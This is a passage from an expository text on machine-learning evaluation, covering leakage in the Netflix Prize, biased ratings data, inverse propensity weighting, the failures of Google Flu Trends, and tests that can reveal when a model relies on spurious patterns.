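To request predictions, Netflix had to give entrants a list of customers, films and dates with the ratings removed, and the list itself contained useful information. Salakhutdinov, Mnih and Hinton (2007), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Collaborative Filtering*, pointed out that knowing a customer rated *Rocky 5* is already a good clue to the kinds of film they like, even without the rating itself. Their model was a network with one layer of units for ratings and another for hidden features of taste.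 It became significantly more accurate when they also gave it the full record of which films each person had rated, including those on the test list. Koren's models used the same record.

The test list mattered most for customers with few ratings. Netflix held back each customer's last nine ratings, or fewer if the customer had rated under 18 films, and split them at random into three sets. It published the stars for one set and listed the films in the other two without them. For a customer with 18 ratings, entrants would on average have seen 12 films with stars and six without, so a third of the films they knew the customer had rated came from the test list.

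A recommender in real use would have some of this information. Netflix knew which films its customers had rented, whether or not they had rated them. Koren and Bell note in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* that people don't pick films to rate at random, so their choices reveal something about their preferences. A recommender can legitimately use the choices a customer has already made.

But entrants could also predict the first of a customer's held-back ratings by looking at which films the customer rated over the following weeks. A working recommender doesn't have this information, because it has to make its prediction before the customer chooses. This is leakage through the test set, much as a patient number can leak information in medical data. ERCIM News' *Who Rated What* describes a 2007 data-mining competition that used Netflix's data and set predicting who would rate which films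 as a separate task.

The size of the leak is uncertain because Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested the effect of the whole record of rated films, not of the later choices alone. The entrants were also open about what they were doing, and it was within the spirit of a contest to predict those particular ratings. Their predictions were right for the wrong reasons only if someone takes a prize score to measure accuracy on films that customers have not yet chosen.

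### Random songs on Yahoo! Music

Most methods of collaborative filtering assumed that the missing ratings were *missing at random*. Roughly, this means that, given the recorded ratings, the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. If people are less likely to rate songs they dislike, the ratings are *missing not at random*. Testing on held-out ratings cannot reveal this, because low ratings are underrepresented there too.

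Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested the missing-at-random assumption on LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's internet radio service. Listeners could rate the song playing, and their ratings influenced which songs they heard later. Between August 22 and September 12, 2006, 35,786 listeners answered a survey and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. They could play a 30-second clip of each song before rating it. The researchers focused on the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs in normal use.

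The random songs received far fewer four-star and five-star ratings than the songs people had chosen to rate. Harsher rating in the survey does not seem to explain the difference. About 1,700 of the random ratings were for songs that the same person had already rated on LaunchCast, and the two sets of ratings agreed well.

From another part of the data, Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely a rating was to be in LaunchCast's records, depending on its value.

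| Rating the listener would give | Chance that LaunchCast had the rating |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

A five-star rating was thus about 20 times as likely to be recorded as a two-star one. In the survey, about 65% of participants said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. But 78% said they rated songs they hated "very often", which seems to contradict the 1.4% in the table, probably because LaunchCast seldom played them songs they hated. If so, much of the selection came from the service rather than from its listeners.

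The researchers then fitted two models to ratings that people had chosen to give, and tested both on the random songs. Each model sorted listeners into groups with similar tastes. One ignored the missing ratings, and the other included the chances in the table. The first model's best average error was 1.21 stars, and the second's was 0.71 stars, about 41% lower.

Adding more groups to the model that ignored missing ratings made it fit the ratings people chose to give more closely, but made its predictions for random songs slightly worse.

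The improvement depended largely on a small amount of random data. Marlin and colleagues had estimated the chances in the table using random ratings from 400 participants whom they left out of the main test. When they let the model adjust those chances, it still beat the model that ignored missing ratings, but by much less. It tended to wrongly treat almost every missing rating as two stars.

The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the participants were volunteers who had clicked on a link and every song in the set already had at least 500 ratings, which excluded obscure music. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact figures, because the same people rated both kinds of song.

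### Displayed predictions that shifted ratings

Even a rating of a randomly chosen film can be misleading if the person sees a prediction before giving it. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) tested this on MovieLens, a film recommendation website run by researchers. They randomly raised some of the predictions shown to users, lowered others and left the rest alone. People's ratings moved towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate, although users could also detect manipulated predictions.

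People were not entirely consistent even without this influence. *Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009), a lecture that summarises the experiment, reports that people who rated a film a second time gave the same rating about 60% of the time. They were more consistent when the site showed them an accurate prediction. A displayed number could therefore sway someone undecided between three stars and four.

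Part of the system's measured accuracy therefore came from its influence on the ratings. Suppose, hypothetically, that people move a quarter of the way from their own opinion towards the prediction they see. Someone who thinks a film deserves two stars but sees a prediction of four would give it 2.5, if the site allows half stars, and the error would fall from 2 to 1.5. If this happened with every rating, the RMSE would fall by 25% without any improvement in the predictions, whereas the Netflix Prize required an improvement of 10%.

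Sami notes that such an effect can partly sustain itself. If someone inflates a film's predicted rating, people who see the prediction rate the film higher, and their ratings then support high predictions for others. A site can measure the effect by hiding the prediction from a random group of users until they have rated the film.

### From predicting ratings to choosing what to show

Netflix never put the full winning system into use. FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes the company's explanation that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix had also become less interested in predicting ratings.

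Netflix did use an earlier contest entry that had improved on Cinematch by 8.43%. MathWorks reports that Netflix first had to adapt the system to handle more than 5 billion ratings, up from 100 million in the contest, with 4 million more arriving every day.

When Netflix mailed DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. Once it moved to streaming, it had records of what people played. It also had to choose which few titles to show each customer, and a predicted star rating was only one thing that could help it choose.

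Netflix judged that a small gain was not worth the cost, and none of its reasons implies that the winning system had learned the wrong thing. Research that compared RMSE with the quality of recommendation lists provides better evidence on that question.

A system can have a low RMSE and still put films in the wrong order. Suppose a customer would give one film five stars and another four. System A predicts 4.4 and 4.5, and system B predicts 4 and 3. System A's RMSE is 0.55 and system B's is 1, but only B ranks the film the customer prefers first.

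In *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*, Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010) compared several leading methods by the short lists they produced. A lower RMSE often did not lead to a better list. A simple method that ignored individual taste beat some common recommenders and almost matched the sophisticated ones. Koren's involvement is notable because he had helped win a prize for reducing RMSE.

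Popular films collect the most ratings, so a list of them will contain many films from a test set, whichever customer receives it. A test that uses only ratings customers chose to give may therefore make such a list look better than it is. The simple method's strong result is good evidence that RMSE and list quality differ, but weaker evidence that personal recommendations add little.

### Inverse propensity weighting

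Lenders cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, and a recommender similarly lacks the ratings that people never gave. If every kind of rating sometimes appears, however, the service can give more weight to the rare kinds. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this method, *inverse propensity weighting*, to recommenders. The *propensity* is the chance that a particular rating will appear in the data. The estimate of average error is

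(1 / number of all person–item pairs) × sum over recorded ratings of (error / propensity)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 listener-song pairs. In 200 of them the listener would give the song five stars, and in the other 800, two. Listeners rate 20% of the songs they love and 2.5% of the others, so the service receives 40 five-star ratings and 20 two-star ratings. System A predicts four stars for everything, and system B predicts three.

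| | RMSE on the 60 ratings received | RMSE on all 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| System B | 1.73 | 1.26 |

An ordinary held-out test would favour system A, although B is more accurate overall. With weighting, each five-star rating counts as 5 ratings (1 / 0.2) and each two-star rating as 40 (1 / 0.025). The 60 ratings then represent 200 loved songs and 800 disliked ones, and the weighted RMSEs match the last column.

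Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on a MovieLens dataset of film ratings. They had filled in the missing ratings with a model's output, so they knew every rating. They then revealed only 5% of the ratings, with low ratings less likely to appear. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another wrongly gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. The usual calculation gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

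The method assumes, among other things, that every rating has some chance of appearing. If listeners never rated songs they disliked, no weight could restore the missing ratings.

The propensities must also be known or estimated. A service knows them if it chooses what to show at random, with set probabilities. If people choose for themselves, researchers can estimate the propensities from a small random sample, or from recorded features such as a customer's age and whether the shop promoted the item. Using recorded features fails if people's choices also depend on something unrecorded that is linked to their opinions, such as a friend's advice. The propensities need not be exact, though. In the simulations, estimates weighted with rough propensities were never less accurate than unweighted ones.

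Large weights make the results less stable. In the song example, the service could easily receive 16 or 24 two-star ratings by chance instead of 20. At a weight of 40, these would represent 640 or 960 disliked songs. Researchers can reduce this variation by limiting the largest weights, but doing so introduces some bias. Weighting also doesn't correct ratings that a displayed prediction has shifted, because it adjusts for which ratings are missing and treats the recorded ones as accurate.

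Schnabel and colleagues also trained a matrix factorization model with these weights and tested it on randomly chosen items. On the Yahoo! songs, weighting lowered the RMSE from about 1.38 to 0.99. They also asked 290 people to shop for a coat in a simulated online store, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. There the RMSE fell only from about 1.10 to 1.05. The researchers had used some of the random ratings to estimate the propensities for songs, but none for coats. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the larger improvement for songs fits Marlin and colleagues' finding that a few random ratings are very useful.

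### Later ways of evaluating recommenders

*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes inverse propensity weighting as widely used. It extends the correction to cases where several factors together affect which items people rate, such as a film's popularity and how much the person likes it. Researchers still use test sets of randomly assigned items, but these are rare because people have to spend time on items they didn't choose. This burden is much larger for a two-hour film than for a 30-second song clip. A company can avoid this burden by randomly assigning customers to different versions of a recommender and comparing what they go on to watch.

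According to GroupLens' *MovieLens belief 2024* (2024), MovieLens used a row on its homepage from March 2023 to May 2024 to ask users how they thought they would rate films they hadn't seen. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) argues that these expectations help to explain what people choose and how recommendations affect them. It cites a field experiment on the site which found that recommendations have a causal effect on users. The expectations fill some of the gaps in the ratings table, but they can be wrong. Researchers can check an expected rating only if the person later watches the film, and people are more likely to watch films they expect to enjoy.

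## Google Flu Trends: part flu detector, part winter detector

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the level of flu in the United States from people's searches, one to two weeks before the official figures came out. Its estimates matched those figures closely over several winters, partly because it counted searches that also rise in winter for reasons other than flu. When a new flu virus spread in the spring of 2009, the system missed most of the first wave. Google revised it, but the new version later produced estimates more than twice the official figure.

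### From searches to doctor visits

The official figures come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, a network of doctors and clinics reports what share of its patients have *influenza-like illness*, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. That share is itself a proxy for flu, because other infections cause the same symptoms.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how Google and the CDC built the system. They took the 50 million most common US search queries from 2003 to 2008 and worked out what share of all searches each one made up, week by week and place by place. The model was

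logit(I(t)) = α × logit(Q(t)) + ε

Here I(t) is the share of doctor visits in week t that are for flu-like illness, Q(t) is the share of searches that are flu-related, and ε is the error. The logit function converts a share into log odds, as in the pneumonia model. If α were 1, doubling the odds that a search is flu-related would raise the estimated share of visits from 2% to about 3.9%.

The team chose the flu-related searches automatically:

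1. They tried each of the 50 million queries alone as Q(t) in each of nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. Each region had 128 weeks of data, and they repeatedly fitted a model to 96 weeks and checked it on the other 32.
2. They ranked the queries by how well their estimates correlated with the official figures in the weeks held back.
3. They added the top queries together one at a time. The sum of the first 45 gave the best match.
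4. They fitted the final model to all 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions).

A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall in exact proportion. The final model's correlation with the official figures averaged 0.90 across the regions for the weeks used to build it. Over 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, the correlation averaged 0.97 and was at least 0.92 in every region.

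### High school basketball

With 50 million candidates, some queries were bound to match the official figures by luck, but luck would not have produced a correlation of 0.97 on new data. A query that rises every winter, for whatever reason, would match in a new winter too. The 1,152 data points covered only four winters, and the team left out the summers because the CDC supplied no figures for them. Requiring a match in all nine regions removed local coincidences, but it would not have removed queries that rose every winter across the country.

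The list of queries showed signs that the system was partly detecting winter. Of the 55 queries ranked just below the chosen 45, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and these made up more than half of the 55 queries' search volume. One topic was high school basketball, which is played during the flu season. Adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations", made the match with flu data much worse.

The 2009 paper describes an automatic cutoff, and the basketball searches fell below it, although critics have said the engineers removed such terms by hand. Ginsberg and colleagues did use the list to check their method. They reasoned that the method would have been invalid if the top queries had seemed entirely unrelated to flu, but all 45 seemed related.

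Many searches that sound medical are also seasonal, so neither a cutoff nor hand removal would have solved the problem. Anyone reading the list of queries would have questioned basketball, but would have had no reason to question bronchitis. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation by Google and the CDC, reports that searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia, made up 42% of the original model's search volume. Searches about related diseases such as strep throat made up 16%, those about antibiotics 12%, and those containing the word "flu" only 2%.

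As an invented example, suppose 100 in every million searches are about bronchitis in a quiet autumn week and 300 are at the height of winter. Flu causes half of the increase, and other winter infections cause the rest. A model fitted to these winters will treat 200 extra searches per million as a full-sized flu peak. An equally large flu outbreak in June would add only 100, so the model would estimate it at about half its true size.

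The searches contained real information about flu. Flu peaked in late December in the 2003–04 season but in February the following season, and a query that followed only the calendar could not have matched both peaks.

### The 2009 pandemic

When a new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, spread through the United States from April 2009, the Google Flu Trends estimates were too low. Ginsberg and colleagues had written that they could not be certain how people would search during a pandemic, and that panic among healthy people might make the estimates too high.

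Cook and colleagues compared the original model with a revised one that Google launched on September 24, 2009. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Period | Original: correlation | Original: error | Revised: correlation | Revised: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.906 | 0.6 | 0.942 | 0.5 |
| First wave, March to August 2009 | 0.290 | 0.8 | 0.945 | 0.1 |
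| Second wave, August to December 2009 | 0.916 | 2.3 | 0.985 | 0.7 |

Google used data from the first wave to build the revised model, so the model's result for that wave was not a forecast. Most of the second wave came after the launch, so it is a fairer test.

The original model's correlation of 0.290 also depends on which weeks are included. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks around the start of May because of the intense news coverage. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) used a different period that included the early spike in illness, and found that the original model explained 91% of the variation in the official figures. But estimates can correlate highly with the truth even if they are always far too low, and the model had still missed the wave. The official share of visits peaked at 2.7% and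 the model's estimate at 1.5%. Over the whole spring, the model estimated only 3% of the above-normal illness in the official figures. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

Cook and colleagues also built models from single queries. Before the pandemic, "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" each followed the official figures closely, so the data gave little reason to prefer one query over the others. During the pandemic, "symptoms of flu" still followed the figures closely, but the other two fell well short of them, especially in the second wave.

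Critics later called the original system "part flu detector, part winter detector". The 2009 pandemic only partly supports that description. The second wave peaked in October, closer to the normal flu season, yet the model's error was almost three times as large as in the first wave, though there was also more illness to detect. Besides its timing, the pandemic was unusual in affecting younger people, and in the first weeks people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor, which raised the official figures. There is direct evidence that the model relied too much on searches for complications, but it is harder to tell how much of the underestimate was due to the time of year.

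The revised model used about 160 queries, 72% of which contained the word "flu". Searches for flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69% of the model's search volume, and searches for antibiotics disappeared from the model.

### Two years of overestimates

The revised model worked well at first, then began to overestimate. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The largest error came in the week of January 13, 2013, when the official figure was 4.52% and the estimate was 10.56%. By Olson and colleagues' measure, the model put that season's excess illness at 2.68 times the official level. It also dated the start of the season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late. Its estimates still explained 90% of the variation in the official figures.

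In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google (2013) suggested that the system overestimated flu in 2012–13 because news reports of a severe season had led worried people to search. The system discarded sudden jumps in searches, because those caused by news usually lasted three to seven days, but that year the extra searching lasted all season. News can affect such a system, since searches for one of the model's queries rose immediately when the New York Times printed it in 2008.

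Lazer and colleagues called this explanation "tenuous". They objected that Google's chart of news coverage seemed to start only in 2010, so it left out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, when the revised model had done relatively well. Google had fitted the model to data from 2005–06 and the first months of the pandemic, which weakens this objection. Their stronger objection is that the estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the heavy coverage. News may explain part of the error in 2012–13, but not the errors of the previous season.

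Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search product had contributed to the overestimates. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. If someone searching for flu clicks on a suggested search for flu treatments, the number of flu-related searches rises even though nobody else is ill. The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began in August 2011. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with the system's errors. But people worried by news about flu might make the same searches. Google kept the model's queries secret, so outsiders could not separate the two explanations.

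Better evidence that the model itself was at fault comes from Google, where Copeland and colleagues re-estimated the worst week with other models.

| Model | Estimate for the week of January 13, 2013 |
|---|---|
| Model in use | 10.56% |
| Same model, refitted to data from 2003 to 2012 | 8.21% |
| Elastic Net | 5.82% |
| Official figure | 4.52% |

Refitting the model would have removed about two fifths of the error. Elastic Net, a method that gives each query its own weight instead of adding them all together, would have removed almost four fifths. Google tried these alternatives after it knew about the failure, so the results may look better than they would have been at the time. Even so, the results show that most of the error was avoidable, whatever had made people search more. In 2011 Cook and colleagues wrote that Google updated its models every year, but Copeland and colleagues later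 wrote that Google had left the 2009 model unchanged because it performed well in the following years.

### Forecasts from old official figures

Flu levels usually change gradually, so even an old official figure is a good guide to the present. The simplest forecast that Lazer and colleagues used was

flu(t) = a + b × flu(t − 2)

where flu(t) is the official figure for week t, and a and b are fitted to past data. In an earlier comparison, the same researchers had used several past weeks and the time of year. The average error of this forecast was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain information that the old official figures lacked.

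Google switched to Elastic Net in 2013 and reduced the influence of searches during heavy news coverage. The next season's peak estimate was still about 30% too high. Over 30 weeks, Flu Trends had an average error of 0.211 points and the forecast from official figures had an average error of 0.233, a difference too small to show which was better. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.085.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) tested an even simpler rule, which predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. The CDC revises its figures as late reports arrive, so the researchers repeated the test with the figures first published and found errors of 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Flu Trends.

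The rule was slower than Flu Trends, which updated its estimate daily. The CDC published each week's figure on the following Friday, so the rule's prediction for a week was ready only when that week was nearly over. The rule also can't detect an outbreak until it appears in the official figures. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but doubts that simplicity is what makes forecasts accurate. Her title suggests adaptability instead. The history of Flu Trends fits that suggestion, since Google left the same model running for almost four years, while last week's figure automatically reflects any change in the virus or the season.

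### Combining searches with official counts

Several researchers built systems that combined search data with official flu figures. Santillana (2014) proposed one that selected search queries automatically and updated each week with new CDC figures. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) found that adding Flu Trends to past official figures reduced the error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data the model used.

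*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) presents a model, ARGO, that combines past official figures with individual queries and refits all the weights using the latest two years of data. The table shows average errors as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's official figure, so a number below 1 means a smaller error than repeating that figure would give.

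| Period | Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 2010–11 | 1.26 | 0.57 |
| 2011–12 | 3.28 | 0.75 |
| 2012–13 | 5.03 | 0.65 |
| 2013–14 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 2014–15 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The Flu Trends result for 2009 may come partly from data that Google used to build the model. ARGO's results are also retrospective, though for each week's estimate Yang and colleagues used official figures only from earlier weeks.

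ARGO also depended on the season. When the 2009 pandemic began, its data on past winters pulled its estimate too low. It corrected itself the following week by giving more weight to searches and less to past official figures. Yang and colleagues warned that a sudden change to the search engine would still affect it, though they expected it to recover quickly. *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking* (2024) develops this approach further by grouping related search terms and extending the tracking to individual states.

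### The case for Flu Trends

Ginsberg and colleagues had written that their system was not designed to replace traditional surveillance and was most useful as a prompt for further investigation. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics judged it against goals it was not meant to meet. Critics had also measured its errors without considering the errors in the CDC's first-published figures, the only ones officials had at the time. Kandula and Shaman found that, excluding 2012–13, the average squared error of Flu Trends was about 2.5 times that of the first-published figures, but its estimates were available about a week earlier.

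They then corrected each Flu Trends estimate using recent official figures and earlier estimates. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall, again excluding 2012–13. In that season, the squared error fell from 5.75 to 0.62. A forecast from official figures alone had an even lower error that season, 0.43, but a higher error than the corrected estimates in the other four seasons. The corrected Flu Trends estimates were therefore a useful supplement to the official figures.

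Google was also fairly open about the results. It published its estimates every week, so anyone could compare them with the official figures, and it took part in the 2011 study that reported the correlation of 0.290. It was much less open about the method. Copeland and colleagues said that publishing the queries would distort the searches, a reasonable concern after what happened with the New York Times. But Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years contained the 2008 model's, and they could not reach anyone at Google about it. Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 and offered its search data to selected research teams.

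### What Google could have tested in 2008

Cook and colleagues wrote that there had been no way to test whether the model would detect an out-of-season outbreak, because none had occurred. A direct test was indeed impossible, since the data from 2003 to 2008 contained only seasonal flu. The econometrician Doornik also notes that official monitoring used to stop from week 21 to week 39, roughly late May to September.

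Google could have checked how much of the correlation between searches and doctor visits was seasonal. Its engineers could have subtracted from each week's figures the average for the same week in other years, then compared what remained. Searches for basketball would probably have lost most of their correlation, while a query closely linked to flu would still have risen early in 2003 and late in 2005. The results would have been rough with only five seasons of data. Searches for bronchitis might also have stayed correlated, because flu causes some bronchitis.

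In *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) compared Flu Trends with the share of laboratory samples that tested positive for flu from 2003 to 2008, using data that already existed when Google launched the system. Flu Trends had a correlation of 0.72 with the laboratory tests, while the CDC's doctor-visit figures had a correlation of 0.85. Because Flu Trends matched the doctor-visit figures imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.94, it would be expected to match the laboratory tests less well than those figures did. If its errors had been unrelated to flu, its correlation with the tests would have been about 0.94 × 0.85, or 0.80. The lower figure suggests that Flu Trends tracked doctor visits for other illnesses better than visits for flu.

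Neither check would have predicted that people would search less for bronchitis and pneumonia in 2009. But Google could have run two estimates, one from queries that mentioned flu and one from queries about complications. The estimates would probably have agreed in 2008, so the data could not have shown which to trust. They would probably have differed in the spring of 2009, giving officials a reason to doubt the low estimate while the first wave was still spreading.

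## Tests that can expose a wrong reason before conditions change

Comparing separate flu estimates from two kinds of search would have tested two possible reasons against each other, which an ordinary held-out test doesn't do. The table lists eight tests that can do this, applied to cases from the earlier sections.

| Test | Would have exposed | Would have missed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an intelligible model fitted to the same data | Asthma scored as protective | Bronchitis searches in Flu Trends | Specialists' time |
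| Build cases in which the possible reasons disagree | Clever Hans | Subprime lenders' interviews | Someone has to suspect the rival reason |
| Invite people to fool the system | Credit listings bought from strangers | Flu Trends' dependence on winter | Participants must learn how the system works |
| Hold out whole sites, periods or regimes | Music ratings that listeners chose to give | Subprime models before 2001 | Outcomes from other places or times |
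| Check whether the inputs reveal a case's source | Source tags on horse photographs | Asthma | Records of where each case came from |
| Compare with a trivial baseline | Netflix Prize scores taken as a measure of personal taste | Trading rules that won by luck | A few hours |
| Look for relations that stay constant | Coloured digits | Asthma | Several different environments |
| Monitor the inputs | More loans with low documentation | Job changers after interviews stopped | Almost nothing |

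It is much easier to match a test to a failure afterwards than to choose the right test beforehand.

### Reading an intelligible model

Testers fit a model with readable parts, such as the additive model of pneumonia deaths, to the data used to build the system they are checking. Specialists then check each feature's effect and mark any that contradict what they know. Someone has to investigate the marked effects, because a surprising effect may come from a spurious feature or a coding error, or it may be a real discovery.

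Review by specialists would have exposed the asthma problem, but probably not the problem with bronchitis searches in Flu Trends, because specialists can overlook a wrong reason that seems plausible.

A readable model also shows only patterns in the data. A neural network fitted to the same data may use different patterns, even if it is equally accurate. A hospital can avoid this problem by using the readable model instead, if that model is accurate enough.

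Larger models take longer to read. At five minutes per part or rule, specialists could read the 56 parts of the pneumonia model in under five hours, while an average rule set from the 1990s, with 204 rules, would take 17 hours. Finding out why a history of chest pain seems to protect patients could take far longer.

### Building cases in which the reasons disagree

A tester can write down what the builders believe the program relies on, along with any plausible alternatives, then find or make cases in which these would lead to different answers. In the example of the red admission forms, following the colour would give more accurate answers than following the blood test, even among patients for whom the two disagreed. The tester should therefore check which of the two the program's answers follow instead of measuring their accuracy.

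The tester can also copy a patient's record, change only the colour of the form, and see whether the system's answer changes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a *contrastive evaluation*. The test needs no new outcome data, because the colour of a form cannot change how ill a patient is.

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by asking questions whose answers nobody in view knew. But changing a borrower's credit score or interest rate in the records would not have exposed the problem with subprime models, because the loan officers' interviews were not among the inputs.

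An altered record must still be one that could occur. In the pneumonia data, a tester who changed asthma from yes to no would also have to lower the patient's disease count by one. Otherwise, the model would receive a combination that never occurs.

The computing costs little. The hard part is thinking of the rival reasons, since each one needs its own set of cases.

### Inviting people to fool the system

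Outsiders may think of reasons that the builders missed, especially if asked to make the system fail. The US Educational Testing Service used this approach with e-rater, its essay-scoring program.

Early supporters of automated scoring justified it by how closely its scores matched those of human graders. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, writes that this proved insufficient. Suppose a program only counts words. Good writers may also write more in a timed exam, so the program could match the graders on most essays. But it would also give a high score to someone who pasted in the same paragraph ten times. Ordinary essays wouldn't reveal this flaw, because students who expect a person to read their work have no reason to repeat a paragraph.

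For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writers to try to trick the essay-scoring program e-rater, to examine how it could misjudge essays if it were the only scorer in an important exam. Later versions of the program flag problem essays as a result of this research, according to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014).

A successful trick shows that a weakness exists, but not how often people will exploit it. Flagging one kind of trick doesn't change the scoring method, so another trick may still work.

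Someone asked, as a test, to raise a stranger's credit score without improving the stranger's finances might well have thought of selling authorized-user listings before websites did. The same kind of test would probably have missed Flu Trends' dependence on winter. Participants could have shown that a burst of searches raised the estimate, but not that the estimate would be too low during a spring outbreak.

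Participants need to know something about how the system works, and that knowledge could help people exploit it. Google gave a similar reason for keeping its flu queries secret.

### Holding out whole sites, periods or regimes

In a stricter version of the held-out test, testers leave out one hospital at a time, build the system with data from the others and test it on the one left out. The worst result matters as well as the average. Testers can do the same with years or with *regimes* (periods or settings with different rules or practices). They can estimate the probability of backtest overfitting in a similar way, using blocks of past prices.

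On Yahoo! Music, models were tested on ratings of randomly chosen songs, a condition held out of training. This test revealed a fault that did not show up in tests on held-out ratings of songs users had chosen themselves.

Testing a model on held-out data can expose a wrong reason only if those data differ in a condition that the model's predictions depend on. An early subprime default model passed when researchers tested it on loans from 1999, because lenders were still screening borrowers then. The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals, but holding out some of the hospitals would probably not have exposed the asthma problem, since doctors everywhere are likely to treat pneumonia patients with asthma promptly.

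The number of sites therefore matters more than the number of patients. Suppose a spurious link fails at one hospital in ten. If testers hold out five hospitals, the link has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of holding at all five. Adding patients from those five would not change that chance, but holding out 22 hospitals would give testers a 90% chance of including at least one where the link fails.

Collecting outcomes at other sites can be slow and expensive. A site also stops being a fair test once the builders have repeatedly adjusted the system to do well there.

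### Checking whether the inputs reveal the source

The 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, asked entrants to detect breast cancer from medical images. Siemens supplied data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked suspicious spots on the images and described each with 117 features. Each patient also had an identification number, which should have been unrelated to cancer.

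Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, who won the contest, grouped the patients by number.

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the contest's test data, so models that used the patient numbers would have scored better on a held-out test. One task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single patient with cancer would disqualify the list. Models without the patient number typically included someone with cancer within about the first 200 patients, while models with it typically did so only after about 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020.

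The winners suspected that the patient numbers reflected different medical institutions. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to include more patients with cancer. This is leakage, because in real use a patient's number would not reveal the diagnosis.

Deleting the patient number would not have solved the problem if the images also differed between number groups, for example because of differences in machine calibration. To check, the team tried to predict each patient's number group from the 117 features, using only spots that were not cancerous. The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest numbers and 0.75 for the highest (0.5 is chance). The features therefore contained a good deal of information about the source, and Perlich and colleagues concluded that every entrant's results were probably inflated. The evidence is imperfect because some of the non-cancerous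 spots came from patients with cancer elsewhere, whose images may differ for medical reasons.

Testers can check a dataset for shortcuts by trying to predict the answer from things that should not matter, such as patient numbers, file names and dates. They can also take cases with the same answer and try to predict where each came from. Success means that a shortcut is available, but the system may not use it.

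This check would have exposed the source tags on the horse photographs. It would have missed the asthma problem, which came from how doctors treated patients rather than from how someone combined the data. An analyst can run the check in about a day if records of the source still exist.

Rosset, Perlich and colleagues report in *Medical Data Mining* that the problem also arose in a 2008 contest about diagnosing pneumonia from hospital files, which the same team won. Entrants could detect where the organisers had removed some of the diagnosis codes that defined the right answer. The researchers warn that leakage also affects proof-of-concept projects, which companies use to decide whether a system is worth building.

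### Comparing with a trivial baseline

A good baseline lacks exactly what the system is supposed to have learned. If the baseline scores about as well as the system, the system's score is poor evidence that it learned this.

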